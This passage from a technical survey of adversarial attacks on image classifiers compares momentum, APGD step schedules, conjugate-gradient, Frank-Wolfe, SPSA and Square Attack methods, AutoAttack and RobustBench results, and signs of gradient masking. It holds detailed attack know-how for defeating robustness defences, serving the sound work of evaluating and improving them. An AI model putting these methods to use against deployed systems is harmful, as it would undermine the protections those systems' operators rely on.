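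Momentum still helps when an attack already uses other methods to improve transfer. One such method, DI, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. DI raised I-FGSM's transfer rate on Inception v3 to 35.6%, and adding momentum raised it to 54.9%. NCS, a more recent attack that builds on momentum, reached 62.8% without DI but took about 14 times as long to run as MI-FGSM.

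### The NIPS 2017 competition

Dong and colleagues entered their method in a competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, and won first place for both untargeted and targeted attacks. The organisers supplied 5,000 images similar to those in ImageNet and chose budgets between 4 and 16 brightness levels. Each attack produced one adversarial image per original, and the organisers ran these images through every defence that other teams submitted.

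The score therefore measured transfer to unknown defences. The winning untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and took ten MI-FGSM steps with a decay factor of 1. The targeted entry used two networks for budgets below 8 levels and five for larger ones. The result shows that momentum and an ensemble worked well together, but not how much each contributed.

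### Attacking several undefended networks at once

A white-box attack on an ensemble is harder than one on a single network because the same image has to fool several networks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* compares ten-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on an ensemble of three ImageNet classifiers whose logits are averaged. One of the attacks, AdaGrad, has no momentum but scales each pixel's step by that pixel's past gradients.

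| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.9% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| AdaGrad | 94.2% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% |

On Inception-ResNet v2, momentum reduced the attack's failure rate from 19.9% to 6.9%. This white-box gain is much larger than those in Dong and colleagues' tests on single networks, and it shows that strong momentum can help when a short attack does not already succeed on almost every image.

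With only ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, some of I-FGSM's searches may have been unfinished, so the gain does not establish that I-FGSM was stuck at local optima. Running it with larger steps and clipping, or with more steps of the same size, would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison includes neither test.

Dong and colleagues' ensemble results suggest that momentum helps more when the attack's task is harder. When they averaged the logits of three networks at a budget of 16 levels, white-box success was above 99% with or without momentum. Averaging the losses instead made the attack weaker, and momentum then raised success from 93.8% to 97.0% on one ensemble.

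### A controlled comparison on robust networks

Croce and Hein came closest to a controlled test of momentum. They attacked 43 networks trained for max-norm robustness, with 100 steps and five restarts each time. They ran every combination of three step sizes and three losses with and without momentum. They used APGD's form of momentum, in which each move includes a quarter of the previous one.

The table gives the average change in robust accuracy when momentum is added, calculated from their results for individual networks. A negative number means that momentum made the attack stronger.

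| Loss | Step $\epsilon/10$ | Step $\epsilon/4$ | Step $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.1 points | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |
| CW | −0.1 points | −0.2 points | −0.6 points |
| DLR | −0.2 points | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |

With each of the three losses, PGD with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$ gave the lowest accuracy more often than any other version of PGD. This is a reason to include momentum in evaluations, but changing the loss matters much more. Under this version of PGD, average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with CW.

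The results behind these averages vary widely between networks. The next table shows robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attacks for six of the networks, with the AutoAttack result as a stricter reference.

| Network | Step $\epsilon/4$ | With momentum | Step $2\epsilon$ | With momentum | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.99% | 44.04% |
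| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.88% | 90.29% | 91.97% | 91.03% | 88.50% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 66.79% | 66.50% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.42% | 71.48% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 36.45% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 31.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 31.9% | 27.6% |

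On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, momentum with a step of $\epsilon/4$ broke only two more of the 10,000 test images. The attacks start from random points, so a difference this small could be chance. On their MNIST network, it broke 59 more, about a quarter of the 238-image gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Without momentum, no step size did as well.

This difference between the datasets was fairly general. With cross-entropy and a step of $\epsilon/4$, momentum lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points on the nine MNIST networks and 0.1 points on the other 34. The largest drop on any network was 1.2 points, also on MNIST. The reason may be that the loss on MNIST networks has more small peaks, which momentum can help an attack get past. That would also explain why, in the restart experiments described earlier, restarts helped far more on the MNIST networks trained with logit pairing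 than on the CIFAR-10 ones.

One exception was a CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues had trained with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. Momentum lowered its accuracy from 45.60% to 44.50%. Shortening the step from $\epsilon/4$ to $\epsilon/10$ without momentum lowered it to 44.45%, so the shorter step helped the attack as much as momentum did. Using both lowered it to 43.63%.

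On the overconfident network by Atzmon and colleagues, momentum had no effect when the attack used cross-entropy. With the CW loss and a step of $\epsilon/4$, the attack reduced accuracy to about 40%, and momentum changed this by only 0.07 points.

Croce and Hein also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four networks, using seven fixed step sizes between $\epsilon/100$ and $2\epsilon$. In every case, the loss levelled off below the value that APGD reached, so momentum did not keep these attacks from settling at a suboptimal loss. Because APGD has the same momentum term, its advantage came from how it changes its step size and returns to the best point found so far.

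Momentum had almost no effect on attacks against networks trained to resist $\ell_2$ changes. Across six networks, three losses and three step sizes, it never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

### When the steps are too large

A step of $2\epsilon$ from any point inside the max-norm budget, followed by projection, moves each pixel to one of its limits, $-\epsilon$ or $+\epsilon$. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, plain PGD switches that pixel between the two limits and never evaluates the values in between.

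The momentum term shortens these jumps. Suppose the pixel alternates between $+a$ and $-a$, in units of $\epsilon$. When it is at $+a$, the gradient sends the ordinary PGD step to −1, while the previous move was upwards by $2a$. The new position is

$$a + 0.75\,(-1 - a) + 0.25\,(2a) = 0.75a - 0.75 .$$

Setting this equal to $-a$ gives $a = 3/7 \approx 0.43$. The pixel now moves $0.86\epsilon$ each time instead of $2\epsilon$, and it takes values inside the budget as well as at its limits.

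On most networks, the attack worked better with shorter jumps. With cross-entropy, momentum lowered the accuracy of 33 of the 43 networks at this step size, by an average of 1.3 points. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, momentum reduced accuracy with the oversized step from 46.46% to 44.99%, close to the 44.83% that plain PGD reached with the smaller step.

Momentum made the attack weaker on nine networks. Five of them used adversarial interpolation, Feature Scattering, sensible adversarial training or bilateral adversarial training, the four defences with the most imbalanced gradients in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Momentum raised the measured accuracy of these five by 1.9 to 6.7 percentage points. Another of the nine was a k-winners-take-all network, whose loss jumps as the image changes. Its measured accuracy rose from 34.19% to 35.97%.

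Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such a large step acts as an informed random search, which can work better than ordinary gradient ascent if a defence has made the loss unsuitable for it. This would also explain why momentum hurts here. If the attack succeeds by jumping widely enough to land on adversarial examples, momentum weakens it by shortening the jumps.

The better of the two versions still overestimated robustness by a wide margin. Plain PGD with a step of $2\epsilon$ left Feature Scattering with 57.31% accuracy using the cross-entropy loss and 46.57% using the DLR loss. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 36.64%.

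Croce and Hein tested only mild momentum, so their averages do not show how well MI-FGSM would perform on the same 43 networks. The smaller tests of stronger momentum by Xiao and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues gave mixed results.

### Conjugate-gradient attacks

MI-FGSM uses the same decay factor at every step, but an attack can also recalculate how much of the previous direction to keep. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, did this with a formula from a classical optimisation method. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient or ACG, computes

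$$s_k = g_k + \beta_k\, s_{k-1}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{g_k \cdot (g_k - g_{k-1})}{s_{k-1} \cdot (g_{k-1} - g_k)},$$

where $g_k$ is the current gradient and $s_{k-1}$ the previous direction, and then moves each pixel by the sign of $s_k$. The formula makes $s_k$ perpendicular to the latest change in the gradient. The search thus turns away from the direction in which the slope has just changed, which can reduce zigzagging across a narrow ridge. Unlike a decay factor, $\beta_k$ can be negative.

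ACG uses APGD's rule for changing the step size but leaves out its momentum term. In tests on 64 robust networks, using the CW loss, 100 steps and up to five restarts, ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on all but one. On about three-quarters of the networks, a single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs. The two attacks needed nearly the same amount of computation per step.

On the 17 CIFAR-100 networks, five runs of ACG beat five runs of APGD by an average of 0.5 points. The differences ranged from 1.01 points in ACG's favour to 0.21 points in APGD's.

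ACG also moved further at each step and switched more often from one wrong class to another. This could help with the problem Gowal and colleagues described, in which an attack climbs towards a class it cannot reach within the budget. APGD's success rate rose quickly and then nearly levelled off, while ACG was still finding new adversarial examples at the end of its 100 steps.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, found that the average size of $\beta_k$ was below 10 at some steps but reached about 500 at others. When it is that large, the previous direction outweighs the new gradient for most pixels, so the attack largely repeats its last move, much as it would if momentum had far too high a decay factor.

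Their revised attack, ReACG, recalculates any unusually large $\beta_k$ from gradients scaled to length 1 and keeps the new value if it is smaller. It also waits longer before first considering a smaller step. On 30 robust networks, ReACG did better than both APGD and ACG in more than 90% of cases. It typically left accuracy 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than APGD did and 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than ACG did. On one ImageNet network, for instance, APGD left 50.92% accuracy, ACG 50.40% and ReACG 50.20%.

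Part of ReACG's small advantage over ACG came from the new timing of the step sizes. In a separate test on five networks, the timing alone lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points. APGD remained stronger than ReACG on two defences that combine a pair of networks. With the CW loss, APGD lowered the accuracy of one defence to 69.42%, compared with 70.10% for ReACG.

These experiments compare two ways of using past steps, so they do not measure the effect of momentum. They suggest that a different direction rule can improve on APGD's momentum, but the gain is only about as large as momentum's gain over plain PGD on the MNIST networks.

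### Frank-Wolfe attacks

In December 2025, a comparison by Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, appeared to favour attacks without momentum. A Frank-Wolfe attack never leaves the budget, so it needs no projection. At each step, it finds the allowed change $v_k$ that would raise the loss most if the current gradient held everywhere, and moves part of the way towards it:

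$$\delta_{k+1} = (1 - \gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k v_k, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}.$$

The momentum version chooses $v_k$ from a running average of gradients, $m_{k+1} = \beta m_k + (1-\beta) g_k$, instead of the current gradient alone.

Korotkova and Katrutsa used an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The best choice of $v_k$ then puts the entire budget on the single pixel value with the largest gradient entry. The table gives the accuracy of two undefended CIFAR-10 networks after ten steps at their largest budget, 64/255.

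| Network | Before the attack | Plain Frank-Wolfe | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 94.37% | 92.08% | 92.13% |
| Vision transformer | 97.28% | 92.08% | 97.22% |

They concluded that the plain method was the strongest on all their models. But the only large difference between the two versions is on the vision transformer, and it is probably due to a copying error. The transformer's reported accuracies under the plain method are identical to ResNet-56's at all four budgets, and so is the average number of changed pixel values, 2.78. After five steps, the two versions had left the transformer with nearly the same accuracy, 97.21% and 97.23%.

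Without that row, the two versions never differ by more than 0.05 points, and on a logistic regression model for MNIST their results are identical. Both attacks were also very weak, because the whole budget allowed only a 64-level change to one pixel value or smaller changes to several. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether momentum helps.

On ResNet-56, the attack with momentum changed an average of 2.01 pixel values, compared with 2.78 without it. Momentum averages gradients, and the largest entry of an averaged gradient changes less often, so the attack returns to the same pixel value more often. Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that this concentration on fewer pixel values limits the attack's strength.

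### Momentum attacks in defence papers

Papers that propose a defence often report MI-FGSM alongside PGD as further evidence of robustness. How much MI-FGSM adds depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the two attacks usually share the same loss and source of gradients, so both are likely to fail if the loss saturates or the gradient is wrong. Croce and Hein's averages suggest that rerunning PGD with a logit-based loss would usually reveal more than adding momentum. MI-FGSM can still be useful if the two attacks fail on different images.

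When the attacker does not know about the defence, momentum can add much more. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) defend ImageNet classifiers by placing a randomised set of small learned filters in front of an existing network. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. In their first set of tests, the attacker had full access to the original network but did not know about the filters, so the tests work like transfer attacks from the original network to the defended one.

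The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. VMI-FGSM is MI-FGSM with a correction based on gradients at nearby points. In the last column, the attacker knows about the filters and averages gradients over them with EOT.

| Network | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT, filters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 76.19% | 67.20% | 53.44% | 74.30% | 53.78% |
| Inception v3 | 76.83% | 73.50% | 65.00% | 76.50% | 50.40% |
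| DeiT-S | 76.67% | 69.37% | 62.49% | 76.24% | 48.15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.66% | 70.95% | 63.90% | 77.30% | 56.74% |

MI-FGSM lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points more than PGD and beat AutoAttack on every network. This agrees with the other transfer results, but it does not mean that momentum improved the search on the defended network, since neither MI-FGSM nor PGD used that network's gradients. The tests in which the attacker knew about the filters used PGD and AutoAttack but not MI-FGSM, so they do not directly measure what strong momentum would add in that setting.

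On ResNet-v2, VMI-FGSM did about as well when the attacker didn't know about the filters as PGD with EOT did when the attacker had full knowledge of them. An attacker with more information should be able to do better, so PGD with EOT may have missed adversarial examples. AutoAttack with EOT reduced accuracy a little further, to 50.12%.

Guesmi and Shafique's results for JPEG compression show that a momentum attack that ignores the defence can be weaker than an attack without momentum that accounts for it. On ResNet-v2 with the stronger of two compression settings, accuracy was 41.27% under PGD and 23.81% under MI-FGSM when both attacks ignored the compression. When the attacker accounted for the compression with BPDA and EOT, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% without momentum.

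## Restarts, adaptive step sizes and search without gradients

In most white-box tests, momentum changes a robustness figure by less than a point, while other remedies have changed some figures by ten points or more. These remedies adjust the attack's step size, target class or starting point, or search without the model's gradient. Each helps with only some failures. Shorter steps, for example, can stop an attack from cycling around a peak, but they don't help if the gradient is zero.

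### How APGD sets its step size

Long steps help an attack leave a low peak and short steps help it climb a high one, so any fixed step size is a compromise. APGD, the version of PGD by Croce and Hein, starts with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps $N$. The attack then

1. starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the budget;
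2. checks its progress at a series of checkpoints, and halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
3. also halves it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since;
4. returns to the best point found so far whenever it halves the step size.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the $N$ steps. Each later interval is 3% of $N$ shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size is $\epsilon/64$ after step 93, or an eighth of a brightness level when $\epsilon = 8/255$.

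The rule in item 3 detects cycles. If an attack repeatedly raises the loss for three steps and loses that gain on the fourth, it passes the test in item 2 because 75% of its steps raise the loss, but the highest loss it has reached stays the same.

In the earlier one-pixel example, the loss has a low peak at 3 and the adversarial examples lie below about −4.5. PGD with a step of 2 gets stuck near that peak. APGD's first steps are 16 levels long, so starting from 1 it moves to 8, then −2.25, then −8, where it succeeds.

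The table compares APGD with the fixed-step version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy, which used momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$. Each figure is the average robust accuracy of the 43 networks trained for max-norm robustness, after 100 steps and five restarts.

| Loss | PGD with momentum | APGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 points |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 points |
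| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 points |

Croce and Hein also compared APGD with the best of six PGD versions on each network, which is a harder test because the best version varies between networks. APGD still won on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. It lost mainly on defences that mask gradients, where a fixed step of $2\epsilon$ worked best and shortening the steps weakened the attack.

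APGD's schedule therefore improves the attack more than momentum does on average, but less than replacing cross-entropy with a logit-based loss, which adds four or five points.

### Targets and starting points

An attack can fail by heading only for a class it cannot reach. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by targeting each wrong class in turn, but on ImageNet that would take 999 runs per image. Croce and Hein targeted only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They compared this with five runs of untargeted APGD from random starting points, using the DLR loss in both cases.

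| Network | Five random starts | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Targeting gave lower accuracy on 35 of the 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but higher accuracy on six of the nine for MNIST. Nine runs take more steps than five, which may explain some of the smaller gains. The extra steps probably don't explain the 12-point gains, because in Ma and colleagues' tests even 100 random restarts of PGD made little difference on Feature Scattering.

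Random starts may vary less than they appear to, because a classifier often responds to different random noise in much the same way. The runs then begin with similar logits and move toward the same class, even though their pixel values differ. A diversified start uses the first few steps to pursue another objective, such as raising a random weighted sum of the logits, and then switches to the attack's usual loss. Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition works similarly, beginning with only one term of the margin. It reduced Feature Scattering's accuracy by about 22 points more than the 100 random restarts did.

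The guided attack by Naseer and colleagues avoids restarts by taking directions from a second network that has no gradient masking. They report that it performs about as well as AutoAttack with much less computation. The attack still optimises on the target network, because adversarial examples built on the second network alone would overfit to that network's weights.

### SPSA and Square Attack

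If the gradient is useless, an attacker can still query the model at different points and compare the losses. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates a gradient this way. It draws $n$ random vectors $v_j$ whose entries are +1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + c\,v_j) - L(x - c\,v_j)}{2c}\, v_j .$$

The attack then uses $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient. The formula measures how the loss changes over a distance $c$, so ripples much narrower than $c$ have little effect on $\hat g$.

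Each vector costs two queries, and the estimate is noisy. For small $c$, a single vector gives pixel value $i$ the estimate

$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{k \ne i} g_k\, v_k v_i .$$

When an attack estimates the gradient from queries along random vectors, each vector's estimate of an entry $g_i$ includes noise from the other entries. This noise averages to zero, but for a CIFAR-10 image, whose gradient has 3,072 entries, its standard deviation is about 55 times $|g_i|$ if the entries are similar in size. With 128 vectors, or 256 queries, about 58% of the estimated signs are right, and a sign step gains about 16% as much as one with the exact gradient. Getting 84% of the signs right takes about 3,000 vectors. Backpropagation gets all of them right with one forward and one backward pass.

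SPSA is still a local search, so like PGD, it can get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. It also fails on an overconfident model if the attacker keeps the cross-entropy loss, because the loss rounds to zero and so do the differences SPSA uses to estimate the gradient.

Square Attack repeatedly picks a random square in the image, changes its pixels as much as the perturbation budget allows, and keeps the change if the loss improves. It does this without estimating a gradient. The squares start at about 80% of the image and shrink as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per image.

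When the gradient is reliable, search without gradients takes a lot of computation and produces a weaker attack. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy, against 44.28% for targeted APGD. But on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack lowered accuracy at least as far as any of the other three attacks in AutoAttack.

Both methods have trouble with randomised models. If the model makes new random choices for every query, the loss may change because of those choices rather than the image, so the attack may keep a useless change or reject a good one. Boytsov and colleagues showed how large this effect can be with three undefended ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of a single network and of an ensemble that chooses among the three at random. The finite-difference attack estimates slopes by changing small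 groups of pixels.

| Attack | Single network | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 2% |
| PGD with finite differences | 3% | 66% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 76% |

The ensemble had almost no robustness, but an evaluator would have measured 66% using only finite differences and 76% using only Square Attack. PGD succeeded even without averaging over the random choices, because the three networks share an architecture and the same adversarial examples fooled all of them.

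Averaging the loss over several queries reduces the problem but requires more computation. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein modified Square Attack to accept a change only if the loss improved on average over 20 forward passes. One such defence still had 78.61% accuracy under this attack, compared with 48.81% under APGD with cross-entropy and EOT.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines attacks that tend to fail for different reasons. It runs them in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far:

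1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps;
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps on each of nine classes;
3. FAB, also with nine target classes;
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within the budget. At each step, it treats the gap between the correct logit and the target's logit as linear. In the max-norm, the distance to the point where this gap closes is then

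$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\|_1}.$$

The overconfident classifier described earlier had a gap of 120 and an average slope of 2 over 3,072 pixel values. The formula gives a distance of $120/6144 \approx 0.0195$, or about five brightness levels. Dividing all the logits by ten leaves this distance unchanged, so overconfidence doesn't affect FAB the way it affects cross-entropy. But FAB still needs usable logit gradients. It also returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a randomised model's next draw can restore the correct label, so Croce and Hein leave it out for such models.

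In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the remaining model, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.03 points higher than reported, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The same AutoAttack settings worked across all 49 models, which suggests that many of the original evaluations had failed for ordinary reasons such as a poor loss or step size.

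The next table shows how differently the four parts performed on four of these models.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Sensible adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
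| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

APGD with cross-entropy broke almost no images on the first model, where FAB broke all of them. On the second model, APGD with cross-entropy broke almost every image, while FAB left more than half correctly classified. On the third, the attacks broke partly different images, so combining them lowered accuracy about 1.2 points further than the best single attack did. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best one, and the gap was largest on the k-winners-take-all defence, whose loss is discontinuous.

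### RobustBench and newer attacks

AutoAttack became the standard test largely through *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists any lower accuracy that another attack achieves. It accepts only models that have mostly nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. These rules exclude many of the defences that need a special attack.

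The k-winners-take-all defence showed that exclusions were not enough. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, but restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished.

In 2021, AutoAttack seemed to expose nearly all the weaknesses that evaluators could find in the leading models. Adding another multi-target attack lowered the accuracy of the top three CIFAR-10 entries by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. The highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack was then 66.58%. By July 2026, the leaderboard had 98 CIFAR-10 models for the max-norm budget of 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the best had 75.28%. The newest dated from 2024.

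*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool, but researchers often run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, while using fewer images can shift it either way. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is one percentage point, which is larger than the usual effect of momentum.

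Other papers deliberately use weaker attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. Running AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would also have separated the models, with less risk of ranking them by how well they mask their gradients. The paper also cites complaints that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters to a real attacker, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy, which counts every misclassified image within the budget as an error.

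Several newer attacks are designed to match AutoAttack with less computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA, which targets each wrong class separately and uses RMSprop, an optimiser that scales each step according to the size of recent gradients. With 30 iterations and a single start, it reached the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on images that the model still classifies correctly despite a high loss. The attack first lowers the probability of the correct class and then, from there, raises that of the most likely wrong class. Liu and colleagues report that it is stronger than earlier gradient attacks with the same amount of computation. But its losses use probabilities rather than logits, so their gradients could round to zero on a very overconfident model, as they can with cross-entropy.

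In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build attack ensembles to fit a chosen number of queries, counting both forward and backward passes. They start with a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, and repeatedly add queries where they improve the robustness estimate most per query. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, an ensemble with 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 defences. Under the max-norm, the best result was 10 of 13.

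They also object to ranking models at a single budget, because one model may be more robust to small changes and another to large ones. The models' true order can therefore depend on the budget, and a more accurate attack wouldn't change that. When they moved away from RobustBench's usual budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking.

### Comparing implementations

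An attack's code can matter as much as its design. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack that always matched this would score 100%.

On CIFAR-10 in the max-norm, targeted APGD scored 97.6%, ordinary APGD 97.5% and I-FGSM 94.6%. No attack that ranked first under any norm used a fixed step size, and the best attacks used momentum only occasionally. The ranking compares whole attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either feature, but it is consistent with Croce and Hein's finding that the step size matters more than momentum.

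The gaps between versions of the same attack were sometimes much larger. On ImageNet in the max-norm, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_1$ norm, the original scored 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default, so it used up its passes before it could explore smaller changes. A full description of an APGD evaluation therefore has to include the loss, the number of restarts and the library.

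### Standard suites and adaptive attacks

One reason to use a standard suite of attacks is that researchers have often misjudged their own defences. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could still evaluate their defences poorly. AutoAttack needs no tuning, takes about as much computation as the average original evaluation in their study, and produces figures that others can reproduce and compare. An adaptive attack, by contrast, takes expert work, and its result depends on how hard the evaluator tried.

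Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued for adaptive attacks by breaking defences whose designers had already tried some adaptive attacks of their own. A fixed suite attacks every model the same way, while an evaluator who understands the defence can remove the part that blocks the search. Attacks built for Ensemble Everything Everywhere reduced its accuracy to 10.9%, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack. Designers can also adjust a defence, deliberately or not, until it does well against a known suite.

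Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensembles show that AutoAttack, the standard suite, is most likely to fail when a model combines randomness with gradient masking. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only APGD with EOT, so it lacks Square Attack, which might reveal masked gradients. Even with Square Attack added, it overestimated the accuracy of the ensemble described earlier by more than 70 points. Randomness alone did not cause the error. They also built an ensemble from three different adversarially trained architectures, without the front ends that mask gradients. PGD left this ensemble with 64% accuracy and AutoAttack left it with 47%, slightly below the 52% that its members averaged when PGD attacked them one at a time.

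Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the evidence supports that use. Stronger attacks have usually found few additional adversarial examples for deterministic networks with ordinary adversarial training. But if a defence uses randomness, preprocessing or an unusual way of combining outputs, high accuracy under AutoAttack is weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked that mechanism directly.

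Language models may eventually make adaptive attacks easier to produce. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can write attacks on published defences without help. For each defence, the model's attack must produce 1,000 images within a stated budget, and the score is the defence's accuracy on those images. According to Talluri's summary of the 2025 results in *AUTO-ART* (2026), the best agent on defences rewritten as simplified exercises succeeded on 75% of them, but on only 13% of defences in their original research code, where another model reached 21%.

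## How to tell that an evaluation is misleading

A stronger attack is the best proof that a robustness figure was too high, but an evaluator needs a reason to build one. Several checks can provide that reason by revealing that the original attack failed, using results the evaluator already has or can get with little computation. Passing them all does not prove that a model is robust.

### Five warning signs

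Athalye and colleagues describe five results that should not occur when a white-box attack works properly:

1. a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
2. a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
3. an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images;
4. random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
5. a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

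*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tests CIFAR-10 networks with most of the attacks needed for these checks. The table gives the networks' accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, unless the heading states another. SPSA is the black-box attack, and AutoAttack is the reference.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
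| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 64.0% | 60.5% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| Feature Scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

If a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably stopped at a local optimum, though it may just have poor settings, such as steps too short to reach the edge of the perturbation budget. This test misses cases where both attacks fail. On Feature Scattering, PGD beat FGSM but still overestimated accuracy by 28.5 points. The test also misses masking in the network trained on FGSM examples, where the first gradient is useless but later ones let PGD succeed. Gomes therefore treats a large gap between FGSM and stronger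 attacks as another sign of masking. But even the undefended network has a gap of 43 points, so this sign can give a false alarm.

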